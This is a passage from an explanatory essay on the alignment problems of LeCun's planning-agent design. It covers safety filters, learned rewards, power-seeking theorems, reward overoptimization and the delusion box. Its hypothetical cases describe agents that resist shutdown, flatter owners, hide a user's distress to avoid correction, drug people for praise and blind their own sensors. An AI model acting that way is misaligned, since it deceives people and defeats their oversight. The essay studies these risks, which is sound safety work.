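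To build it, people label camera images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns to give each representation z a margin m(z), which is positive for safe states and negative for failures. This catches a failure only once it has happened. To act in time, the filter also has to recognise states in which nothing has gone wrong yet but every available action leads to failure. It computes a safety value S for each state:

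S(z) = min{ m(z), maxₐ S(f(z, a)) }

Here f is the world model and a is an action. The formula gives the value at the worst moment on the path that follows the best available action. If S is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does.

Suppose a household robot is pulling a mug from a crowded shelf. A neighbouring glass has a margin of 1 when steady, 0.5 when tilting and −1 when broken. Once the glass tilts, every action ends with it broken, so the value of the tilting state is min(0.5, −1) = −1, although nothing has broken yet. From the steady state, a hard pull makes the glass tilt and a gentle pull leaves it steady. The robot can still choose the gentle pull, so the value of the steady state is min(1, max(1, −1)) = 1.

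The exact calculation is impossible for representations with hundreds of numbers or more. Nakamura and colleagues instead train a network to approximate S by trial and error inside the world model, where spilling does no harm. The same training produces a fallback policy, which picks the action that keeps S as high as possible. Before the robot acts, the filter predicts the next state. If S at that state is above a small threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

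The filter thus works like a hard constraint, and the fallback policy settles what the robot does instead of the unsafe action.

Nakamura and colleagues compared the filter with a weighted penalty in simulation. A robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. When they trained its policy with a penalty for toppled blocks and tuned the weights, it toppled a block in 36% of 50 runs. With the filter, this fell to 20%, and successful lifts rose from 64% to 80%. In one unsafe sequence, the filter detected at step 14 that the blocks were bound to fall, while the classifier alone didn't detect a failure until step 28. Another filter, which estimates the risk of a violation and rejects actions above a chosen level, was very sensitive to that level. At the stricter of two settings, it still let blocks fall in 22% of runs and left the task unfinished in 70%.

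Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a real robot arm that had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The training data contained 1,300 recordings, including 150 of spills. They also trained a deliberately bad policy on demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed. On its own, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts. With the filter, it spilled in 4, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. The filter did not interfere with a good policy.

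The filter also overrode human operators. It blocked an operator's attempt to jerk the bag up by its closed end, but allowed the operator to lift it by its open end. This kind of guardrail takes priority over an operator's orders, which helps when an order would cause a spill but gets in the way when the classifier is wrong. The operator can't correct the filter on the spot. Its developers can retrain it, but they have to recompute the safety value for every new constraint.

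### When the world model is wrong

The filter judges an action by the future that the world model predicts, so it makes mistakes when the prediction is wrong. Nakamura and colleagues tested their filter on bags it had not seen in training. It still prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours, but not from bags of M&M's, which are stiffer and hold sweets of a different weight. The researchers suspect that the encoder encoded the new bags as similar to the old ones, but the world model had never learned how the new bags move.

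An error can also make the filter too cautious. When the training data for a simulated car contained no right turns, the filter classified states as doomed if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

A world model's errors are dangerous when they make an unsafe action look safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a car that must stay out of two regions, one of which never appeared in the training data. When the world model predicted the result of driving into the unfamiliar region, the predicted car jumped out of it to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction will approve the drive. Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar doesn't help, because the model has replaced an unfamiliar state with a familiar one.

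Their filter, UNISafe, checks the transition instead. Several networks independently predict the next state, and the filter measures how much they disagree. High disagreement suggests that the model lacks experience of this action in this state. If the disagreement u exceeds a threshold ε, the filter treats the transition as a failure, using the combined margin

min{ m(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant that sets the scale. The robot then avoids unfamiliar territory for the same reason that it avoids known accidents.

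Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, with the top block landing on the bottom one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the results were:

| | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Original filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The improvement came with more intervention, as UNISafe replaced about 38% of the robot's actions, compared with about 7% for the original filter. On a real arm playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down, and the tower again fell less often with UNISafe than with the original filter.

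A 20% failure rate is far from safety by construction, and Seo and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for the whole system. They set the threshold with a statistical method that limits false alarms in familiar situations but does not guarantee that the filter will notice every unfamiliar one. The model can also be wrong about situations that resemble its training data. Measuring uncertainty also does not help with harms that nobody labelled as failures, such as frightening the family's cat.

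### A reward that users can adjust

Goal pictures and failure labels both require people to know in advance what they want to see or avoid. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton propose letting users correct the objective as they go. The proposal is for future agents and has no experiments to support it. They expect these agents to learn mostly from their own long-running experience. *Notes: Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) lists features of such agents, including rewards that come from the environment and not from people's judgements made in advance.

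Such a reward would combine measured signals. If a user asked an agent to improve her fitness, a neural network would turn her heart rate, sleep and step count into a single number for the agent to raise. The user would then say how satisfied she is, and her feedback would adjust the network, changing which signals the agent pursues. This two-level design could let a small amount of feedback guide a large amount of learning.

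In a simple version, the reward is the number of steps in thousands plus the hours of sleep. A day with 10,000 steps and six hours of sleep scores 16, and a day with 6,000 steps and eight hours scores 14, so the agent pushes the user to walk more. When she complains that she is tired, the network triples the weight on sleep. The first day now scores 10 + 18 = 28 and the second 6 + 24 = 30, so the agent encourages her to go to bed earlier.

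This is close to the reverse of LeCun's rule that nobody may change the intrinsic cost. It would make the agent easier to steer than a goal picture or a fixed guardrail, and it would let people repair a badly chosen reward. Silver and Sutton suggest that, in the familiar example of a machine that turns everything into paperclips, signs of human concern could change the reward before the machine used up the Earth's resources. They concede that this does not guarantee perfect alignment.

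Steven Byrnes argued in April 2025, in *The Era of Experience Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, that the proposal leaves open how to give such an agent acceptable motives. In the discussion below the post, he predicted that correction by trial and error would keep working on present systems, and that AI companies would soon fix the dishonesty of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. He reasoned that if training can teach a model that a right answer in mathematics is good, it can also teach the model that flagrant lying and cheating are bad, because feedback is readily available for both. His concern is with future agents in which reinforcement learning plays a much more central and powerful role, and he thinks Silver and Sutton have the same agents in mind.

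The dispute is therefore about whether correction still works when the agent can anticipate it. The fitness agent in the example doesn't know that a complaint will change its reward. A more capable agent could predict that the complaint will lead to fewer steps. If it still judges plans by the old weights, it has a reason to prevent the complaint, for example by hiding how tired the user has become. Soares and colleagues make the same argument. Silver and Sutton answer that people will correct the reward in time, but this assumes that the signs of human concern still reach the network when the agent would do better without them.

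### Which parts of the 2022 design exist

*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) summarises LeCun's design by its planning loop, and V-JEPA 2-AC runs that loop on a real robot arm. The planner Liu and colleagues studied adds several levels of planning, with the upper levels choosing subgoals for the lower ones. This does part of the configurator's job, although the final goal is still a picture supplied from outside. V-JEPA 2-AC's planning cost has only one term, so the system has no module for weighing one drive against another.

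Some working systems also have guardrails, but these are learned filters outside the planner, not the fixed terms inside the cost that LeCun described. Each filter covers a narrow set of accidents. The filters' failure classifiers come closest to his "pain" drive, although they detect a spilled bag or a fallen block, not damage to the robot.

Of the other drives, curiosity has been used the longest. Terver and colleagues cite work from 2017 and 2020 that used curiosity, or the information an agent expects to gain, to direct its exploration. None of the planners and filters described here has a cost term for the social drives (human company, praise, and the joy or pain of people nearby) or the term for submission to humans that LeCun called for in 2025. Silver and Sutton's fitness agent comes closer because its reward would depend on a person's health and satisfaction, but it would respond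 to tracker readings and the user's reports.

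## Why the proposed drives may not give a controllable agent

None of these planners has LeCun's social drives, so the argument about those drives has had to rely on the descriptions in his 2022 paper. The most detailed criticism is Steven Byrnes's *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). Byrnes argues that some of the listed drives would give the agent reasons to escape human control, and that the drives intended to make it kind would probably fail to do so.

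### Hunger, pain and curiosity

An agent driven by hunger, pain and curiosity can satisfy those drives more reliably if it does not depend on people. Suppose a robot's cost rises as its battery runs down, and it predicts that its owner might not recharge it. It can then lower its expected cost by finding its own power supply, or by flattering the owner into recharging it. If people might damage the robot, its pain drive gives it a reason to keep out of their reach. If they might give it nothing new to do, its curiosity gives it a reason to explore without permission.

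The size of this incentive can be worked out in a simple case. Say the owner refuses a recharge with probability 0.1, and running flat costs 100. Waiting for the owner then costs 0.1 × 100 = 10 in expectation. The robot could instead hide a spare charger behind the sofa, which costs 3 in effort. Hiding the charger saves 7, so a guardrail against private power supplies deters the robot only if the penalty is above 7. In general, if the probability of refusal is p, running flat costs L and securing a supply costs c, the penalty has to be larger than

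pL − c

This threshold depends on how far ahead the robot plans, because one hidden charger can be used for many nights. Over ten recharges with the same risk each time, the expected cost of relying on the owner is 100, and the threshold rises to 97. A penalty of 8 would deter a robot that considers only tonight, but not one whose critic considers the next ten nights.

The penalty also applies only to the plan that the designers anticipated. Suppose flattering the owner costs 0.5 and lowers the probability of refusal to 0.02. The total expected cost is then 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, which is less than the cost of the hidden charger, and a guardrail against private power supplies does not prevent flattery.

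Byrnes argues that an agent may be unable to learn without curiosity, and that leaving these drives out would not remove the problem because ordinary goals also create it. An agent that wants to design a better solar cell, for example, has reasons to stay switched on and gather resources.

Another response is to treat the robot well. People also feel hunger, pain and curiosity, and many of them work very well with others. In the example, an owner who refuses only one recharge in fifty brings the cost of waiting down to 2, and the robot waits. But Byrnes points out that most people also value kindness and friendship for their own sake. Sociopaths feel hunger and pain too, and treating them kindly does not make them kind in return. The robot waits only because waiting has the lower cost, so if somebody leaves a charger within its reach and the cost of securing a supply falls to 1, it will take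 the charger.

### The dispute over dominance

LeCun thinks that people who fear AI taking control confuse intelligence with a desire for power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue that intelligence is a means of pursuing goals and does not supply the goals. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, and AI systems did not go through natural selection. Not all intelligent animals seek dominance, either. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not try to dominate each other.

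The recharge example is compatible with all of this, because the robot hides the charger due to a term for its battery in its objective, without any wish to dominate anyone. Stuart Russell made the same point in a Facebook discussion of the article, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). He returned to his coffee-fetching robot with a toy model in which a human may switch the agent off and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The optimal plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human will switch the agent off.

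Zador objected that killing people would rarely be the best plan, because they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. Russell answered that his claim was about the model as he had defined it. Much of their disagreement is about the cost c. In Russell's model, pressing the button has no cost, so any risk of being switched off justifies it, while Zador assumes that the cost would be very high. In the recharge example, the robot hides the charger if doing so costs 3 and waits if it costs more than 10. Russell's model shows that an agent can have a reason to disable people without any drive to dominate them. A real agent might or might not act on that reason, depending on its options, and a more capable agent is likely to have options with lower costs. Some of these involve no violence. For example, Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its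 off switch, and Russell replied that people also want to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

One of LeCun's several practical answers was that the robot has no interest in self-preservation once it has delivered the coffee. That works for a single errand, but drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity are never completed. According to a magazine interview quoted in the discussion, LeCun had told the BBC that robots would not be built with human drives such as hunger and self-preservation. His 2022 design includes hunger, in the form of a low battery.

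LeCun's main answer was that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms, which he compared to building cars without brakes. He also argued that instrumental subgoals, which an agent pursues only because they serve another goal, are much weaker than hardwired objectives. But in an agent that adds up costs, a subgoal has no fixed strength. Getting the charger is worth 7 to the robot in one version of the example and 97 in another. Guardrails can outweigh such incentives, as LeCun said, but only if the designers foresee the plan and set a large enough penalty. Richard Mallah, another participant, doubted that designers could write every necessary caveat into an objective.

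LeCun accepted that designers cannot predict every consequence of an objective, and concluded that they must be able to update it. His example was Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks when that objective caused problems. Russell saw this as support for his view, since a company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. The example is weak evidence of whether an agent would accept correction, because Facebook's engineers did not have to overcome a system that was planning to keep its old objective.

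LeCun has also changed his position on correction. In 2019 he expected AI systems to be easier to control than people because "we will be able to directly modify their intrinsic objective function". His 2022 rule that the intrinsic cost must be immutable excludes such changes. Designers could still train the critic, which matches his 2019 suggestion that the objective should have a trainable part through which handlers teach the system to behave.

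The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the exchange, thought part of the disagreement was about acceptable risk. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing a misaligned objective, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when humanity's survival was at stake. Bengio also worried that more powerful agents would make mistakes that do more damage and leave people less time to react.

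### What is true of most reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied part of this question mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asking which behaviour is optimal for most reward functions in a given environment. To define "most", they swapped a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way and counted how many of the resulting functions favoured each behaviour.

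Suppose a robot can end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, working in the kitchen or working in the living room. It maximises its average reward over the long run, so only the final state matters. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways, and in four of them the robot does better by staying on. With ten possible final states and ten different rewards, it would do better by staying on in nine-tenths of the assignments.

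The general theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one with the states relabelled. Under a condition on how these sets relate to the remaining outcomes, ending up in the larger set is optimal for at least as many reward functions as ending up in the smaller one. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent cannot leave, while staying on gives access to many others. An agent that maximises long-run average reward therefore tends to avoid shutdown.

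Turner and colleagues define an agent's *power* in a state as, roughly, the reward it could obtain from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open gives the agent more power and is also optimal for most reward functions. However, the action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with power 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

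The theorem is also limited to optimal behaviour in environments with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe, and trained agents in complex environments are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold beyond these conditions, but they have not proved this. They also do not establish when a power-seeking agent would take power away from people.

Their method of counting matters most for LeCun's proposal because it gives equal weight to every way of swapping the rewards, while designers choose a reward function deliberately. Someone who writes a large penalty for resisting shutdown is trying to pick one of the exceptions. So the theorem does not show that guardrails fail, although LeCun still needs a way to write them. It does undermine the idea that an agent will avoid shutdown only if it has a survival instinct.

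### Scoring joy, praise and pain

LeCun's list includes drives that could counteract the incentive to escape control, such as the empathy and praise terms. Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write them for this kind of agent. Because LeCun's paper describes them in only a few phrases, Byrnes had to guess how a designer might build them.

In his reconstruction, the robot first records video while moving around more or less at random. People then rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: how much the robot is interacting with humans (I), how much joy nearby humans feel (J), how far the robot is in human company (H), how much a human is praising it (P), and how much pain a human is in (N). A weighted sum combines the ratings:

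Score = w₁I + w₂J + w₃H + w₄P − w₅N

The designers train a neural network to predict this score from any frame. They then freeze the network and make it part of the intrinsic cost, so that a high predicted score lowers the cost.

Suppose all the weights are 1, and a family dinner where the robot helps scores 6 + 7 + 9 + 3 − 1 = 24. Byrnes imagines a robot that straps people into beds and keeps them on drips of morphine and heroin, while they deliriously keep thanking it. This scene could get the highest rating on the first four questions and the lowest on pain, for a score of 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 − 1 = 39. The ratings could all be accurate, because the questions leave out consent and health. Designers can add questions about those, but they may overlook something else.

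Byrnes acknowledges that the robot might not drug anyone even if drugged patients would get a high score, because the critic also has to rate the plan highly. Similarly, a person can refuse an addictive drug. He still guesses that some failure of this general kind is likely.

In the comments on the post, one reader proposed a better target for the scorer: predicting how people today would judge the future if they were properly informed and free from manipulation. The reader conceded that it could still be hard to make an agent pursue this target, even if the agent understood it. Byrnes agreed that designers could easily improve on the paper's wording, but he wanted a strong reason to believe that the resulting agent would not turn against people.

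### Two chances to generalise badly

Byrnes identifies two places where learning can go wrong. The scorer learned from videos that people labelled, but the robot will later encounter scenes unlike them. The critic learned from the costs of past situations, but the robot will later consider plans unlike anything it has done. For example, a household robot may have learned from a thousand dinners how people respond to its help, but have no experience of how they respond when it rewires the house.

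The planner makes both problems worse because it looks for low-cost plans. If the scorer wrongly gives a very high score to one unusual scene, random behaviour will almost never produce that scene, but a thorough search may find it. In Byrnes's example, an agent notices that films of happy people trigger the scorer, so it starts making its own films and finds that certain strange textures raise the score further. This is also a case of input tampering. The films seem harmless until the agent realises that people might want to turn them off.

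The critic can make similar mistakes before the agent has acted. Suppose an agent that can invent new technology compares a huge range of plans, and the critic greatly underestimates the cost of one of them. The agent would score that plan as a brilliant solution that nobody had thought of, even though people would call the estimate an error.

During the 2019 discussion, LeCun suggested that if AI systems became powerful enough to foil people's attempts to set good objectives, equally powerful AI systems could set the objectives. He compared these to the *discriminators* that train image generators by judging their output. Bengio replied that discriminators and critics tend to be biased. A generator trained against a discriminator that never changes can learn to produce only one kind of output. A frozen scorer for human joy would be similarly limited, since it could not learn from the agent's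 latest attempts to get a high score.

One possible protection is to penalise the agent for entering unfamiliar situations. UNISafe, a safety filter that treats uncertain predictions as failures, does this for a robot arm, but the arm leaves more tasks unfinished. Byrnes sees promise in the general idea but warns that the obvious versions would stop an agent from learning new things or doing research. He also mentions that if researchers could read the trained critic well enough to see what it rates highly, they could check the agent's motives directly, and the intrinsic cost would not need to be perfect.

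### Measurements of learned rewards

Researchers have measured how learned scorers fail in language models. A *reward model* learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer, and developers then optimise a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. To see where this goes wrong, researchers need to know how good the answers really are, but repeatedly asking people is expensive.

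In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people. They treated its score as the true reward and used its choices between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, the proxies. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores. They did this with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected.

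The true reward at first rose with the proxy score and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, the true reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the language model's answers from its original ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n reward peaks at 1 when d = 2. At d = 4 it is back to 0, so all the improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

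Random errors in the proxy would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy then has an expected true reward 2 points above average. The expected gain is half the gain in proxy score, but choosing a higher-scoring answer still helps on average. Because the true reward fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have had some other form. Byrnes's strange textures, which raise the score without making anyone happier, are one kind of error that could cause a fall.

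Larger proxies and more training data delayed or reduced the problem. A penalty for moving away from the original language model had the same effect on the true reward as stopping the optimisation early. Increasing the language model's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters did not make it exploit the proxy more, and the true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. This is some evidence against the expectation that more capable agents will exploit their proxies more, but the comparison covers only two models, and neither was planning actions in the world.

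The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences. The study measured true reward by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers.

Designers could respond by collecting more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how much this helps. In their theoretical model, the best achievable improvement in true reward grows roughly as

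√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the limit on how far the optimised policy may diverge from the original one. Raising K beyond about log M brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation, so designers can safely optimise harder only if they have many more labels.

They tested this with a judge of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the amount of optimisation that gave the highest true reward. A curve based on √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak with noise-free labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but both curves flatten quickly. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) only from about 2.5 to 3.6.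 Doubling it from its value at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons.

If a scorer for human joy behaved the same way, a better planner would soon need far more labelled video than anyone could collect. Whether it would is very uncertain, because these experiments used answers to written prompts and an artificial judge. LeCun's agent could do better if it learned from varied experience, or worse because its planner has no original policy to stay close to. Staying close to recorded plans helped in Liu and colleagues' maze. Aouad and colleagues also cite work in which cautious scoring, or combining several reward models, reduced over-optimisation.

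These studies measure how much true reward an agent gains or loses, not whether it causes a disaster. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most published examples of reward hacking are benign and that developers can usually fix the objective. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. An immutable intrinsic cost that scores states of the world is a fixed objective of this kind, so the result is relevant to LeCun's design wherever the conditions hold.

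### Proposed repairs

Byrnes's reconstruction gives the scorer raw video, but LeCun's intrinsic cost takes latent representations as input. A reader of Byrnes's post pointed this out, and Byrnes accepted that latent inputs might help the scorer generalise. A good representation could, for example, encode a smile the same way in daylight and lamplight. But he expected this only to reduce the problem, and the critic would still have to generalise to unfamiliar plans.

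He also thought that latent representations could make labelling harder. Suppose someone feels physically well but is deeply distressed. The cost should perhaps be low if the agent's representation mainly encodes the physical comfort, and it should be high if the representation mainly encodes the distress. A person watching the video cannot tell which aspect the agent has encoded, so they would have to interpret the numbers inside the representation to label it correctly.

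Another suggestion was to train a network on large amounts of unlabelled video, then use a few labels to teach it to recognise feelings. Byrnes replied that he had assumed designers would do this anyway, since it is standard practice. Nakamura and colleagues' spill filter also used a classifier trained on learned representations, and it still failed on the M&M's.

Roman Leventov's *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes adding an *altruism controller* to the architecture. The controller tracks how much social terms contribute to each type of plan, and how much terms such as power, resources and curiosity do. The normal balance depends on the situation. Saving energy may reasonably dominate when the robot plans a single arm movement, but the happiness of the people around it should usually matter more when it plans a whole day. If a plan departs sharply from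 the usual balance, the controller makes the agent reconsider at a higher level, or has the configurator adjust the actor so that it proposes more prosocial plans.

Suppose social terms usually account for 80% of the cost reduction from the robot's daily plans. If a plan to spend the day collecting chargers gets 95% of its reduction from the battery term, the controller flags it. This check addresses the incentives created by hunger, pain and curiosity. It would not stop the robot from drugging its owners, because that plan scores as extremely sociable. Collecting chargers could also pass if the critic had learned that a fully charged robot gets more praise, since part of the benefit would then count as social.

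Leventov acknowledges that the controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it, and he does not claim to guarantee safety. He also disagrees with the aim of complete obedience, because a fully controllable robot could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Some conflict between social and selfish motives might be useful, as it is in people.

Leventov also suggests adding parts to the critic that judge whether a plan shows sound ethics, science and reasoning. A reader replied that this was still far from anything a programmer could implement, and that they would have no idea what code to write even if only one person's opinion mattered. Leventov himself says that people disagree about these subjects and that his proposal would require an enormous amount of new science.

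Byrnes does not think the problem is hopeless. He estimates that the human brain's equivalent of an intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode. His research looks for a usable version modelled on human social drives. But he wants the problem solved before researchers build the rest of the architecture, because otherwise they might learn to make a powerful agent before they know how to make it care about people. LeCun instead expects engineers to correct mistakes as they appear, as they did with early jetliners.

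In the discussion of his post, Byrnes also said that the paper's proposal would "almost definitely" lead to AI systems that want to kill people. His arguments show only that the drives create incentives to escape control and that the proposed safeguards are unreliable. The strength of those incentives would depend on costs and probabilities that nobody has measured in such an agent.

### A frozen cost on a changing representation

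Even a perfect scorer could stop working if further training changes the latent representation it reads. Byrnes raised this problem and said he was confused about how the design was supposed to handle it.

Suppose the representation contains two numbers, the first for the volume of music and the second for how hard a child is crying, and the frozen pain term sets the cost equal to the second number. If the child is crying hard and the music is quiet, the representation is (1, 9) and the cost is 9. After more training, the perception module might encode the same information in the opposite order. The same scene would then become (9, 1) and its cost would fall to 1, while a loud party with no one crying would have a cost of 9.

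Swapping the two numbers does not change the prediction error if the world model learns the new order along with the perception module. Training the agent to predict therefore does nothing to preserve the meaning that the cost relies on. In a real system, the change would probably be gradual and spread across thousands of numbers, which would make it harder to notice.

The simplest remedy is to freeze the perception module too, as Assran and colleagues did before training their robot's world model. The intrinsic cost then keeps its meaning, but the robot cannot improve how it perceives new objects or situations. Designers could instead keep the labelled videos and retrain the scorer whenever the representation changes. That would restore the scores for scenes like those in the videos, but the scorer might score other scenes differently than before. It would also break LeCun's rule that the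 intrinsic cost must not learn.

Leventov, replying to Byrnes, thinks how quickly a system's parts change matters more than whether they are fixed or trainable. He uses "immutable" for modules that people update very slowly and carefully, between versions of the system. The high-level parts of the world model could learn just as slowly, so that the critic, the safety modules and human understanding could keep up. He suggests that these parts might have to stay largely the same over any five-year period, because he thinks people would need at least that long to adjust to a new kind of mind. Separate networks could also translate the agent's representations into text for people to check. He does not know how to train those networks alongside the critic, but considers this a solvable engineering problem.

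Slow learning would limit an agent whose main appeal is that it learns for itself how the world works. Drift in the representation also doesn't affect the hunger term, which can use a voltmeter reading instead. As a result, the robot may stop responding correctly to a crying child while still having just as strong a reason to hide a charger.

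## When a cost computed from perception rewards false perception

A drifting representation can lower an agent's cost by accident. An agent may also have a reason to lower it on purpose, because its actions affect what it perceives and its cost depends on those perceptions. Theorists had studied this problem in idealised agents for more than a decade before LeCun published his design.

### The delusion box

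*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) places a *delusion box* between an agent and its surroundings. The box can change any observation before it reaches the agent. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a short program for the box to run. At first the box passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can program it to report anything, much as a robot can tape a photograph over its camera.

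Ring and Orseau compare four agents. All of them plan perfectly, which no real computer could do, and they differ mainly in what they maximise:

- The reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward that arrives as part of each observation. It programs the box to report the highest possible reward at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent succeeds when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and an early success counts for more. It has the box produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success.
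- The prediction-seeking agent scores whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It has the box produce a simple, predictable series.
- The knowledge-seeking agent looks for observations that rule out as many theories of its environment as possible. It does not use the box consistently, because it learns little from signals that it wrote itself.

For the reinforcement-learning agent, the argument comes with a threshold. Let P be the probability that the agent assigns to the box's existence, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P, because the box delivers a reward of 1 if it exists. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent would get a perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

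P > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, P must exceed 0.67, and if it earns 0.9, P must exceed 0.91. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be as sure as it needs to be. They present these results as arguments, not complete proofs.

The reinforcement-learning agent needs to falsify only the reward, so it can still see everything else. This matters in their second setting, where the environment can rewrite the agent's program. Under certain conditions, they argue, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to survive. It already gets the maximum reward from the box, so it can lose reward only if it loses the program that keeps the box running. A tidying robot that had taped over its camera would likewise have a reason to stop its owner from removing the tape.

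### A cost on the modelled world

As a remedy, *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes that an agent first learn a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then compute its utility, which plays the same role as a reward, from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this to how he judges his dogs' happiness. He cannot see them as he writes, but his mental model makes him confident that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy.

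He demonstrates the idea in a tiny world with three true-or-false variables. They follow a fixed rule, except that at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them flips. The agent can observe two of the variables and scores 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite both observations with values of its choice, but this would not change the third variable and would deprive the agent of the readings it needs to infer that variable. After 70 steps without looking, the chance that at least one flip has changed the sequence is just over 50%. The agent therefore leaves its observations alone.

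Hibbard proves this for his example but not for a broad class of agents, and the proof depends on the random flips. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from further observations, so it would have no reason to protect them. Designers also have to describe in advance what the utility depends on, and the description has to match something in the agent's learned model. If nothing in the tidying robot's model corresponds to a toy, the robot fails or has to keep learning until something does.

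The difference between the two kinds of cost is easy to see in the tidying robot. Suppose visible mess costs 10, cleaning it up costs 4 in effort, and covering the camera costs 1. The totals are

| | Clean the floor | Cover the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Cost computed from the picture | 4 | 1 |
| Cost computed from the modelled floor | 4 | 1 + 10 = 11 |

If a cleaning robot's cost depends on how much mess appears in its camera image, the robot will cover the camera with tape. Tape doesn't lower a cost computed from the robot's model of the floor, because the model still includes the mess, so the robot cleans instead.

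This protection depends on the robot's memory. Suppose that covering the camera makes the model forget the mess with probability p. The expected cost of covering is then

1 + 10(1 − p) = 11 − 10p

which is less than 4 when p is above 0.7. A robot that can foresee its own forgetting will then cover the camera, even though its cost depends on the modelled floor.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard acknowledges that errors in the model cause errors in the utility. He thinks such errors would usually lead to cruder failures first. His note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. That person has a reason to avoid the mistake, because it harms him. Forgetting the mess, however, lowers the robot's cost, so a planner that can predict the forgetting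 has a reason to cause it.

A perfect model does not always help either. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) examines Hibbard's argument and finds that some utility functions directly assign high utility to self-delusion, even if they depend on the state of the world. One of LeCun's proposed drives could be of this kind. He wants the cost to be low when the agent is "perceiving joy in nearby humans". If the term measures the perception of joy rather than the joy of the people nearby, a film of laughing faces satisfies it completely, even when the robot knows that it is watching a film.

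### Tracing paths from action to reward

Working through individual examples cannot show whether a whole design is free of such incentives. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses *causal influence diagrams*, which show how an agent's decisions can affect its reward. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one item to another means the first can directly affect the second, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

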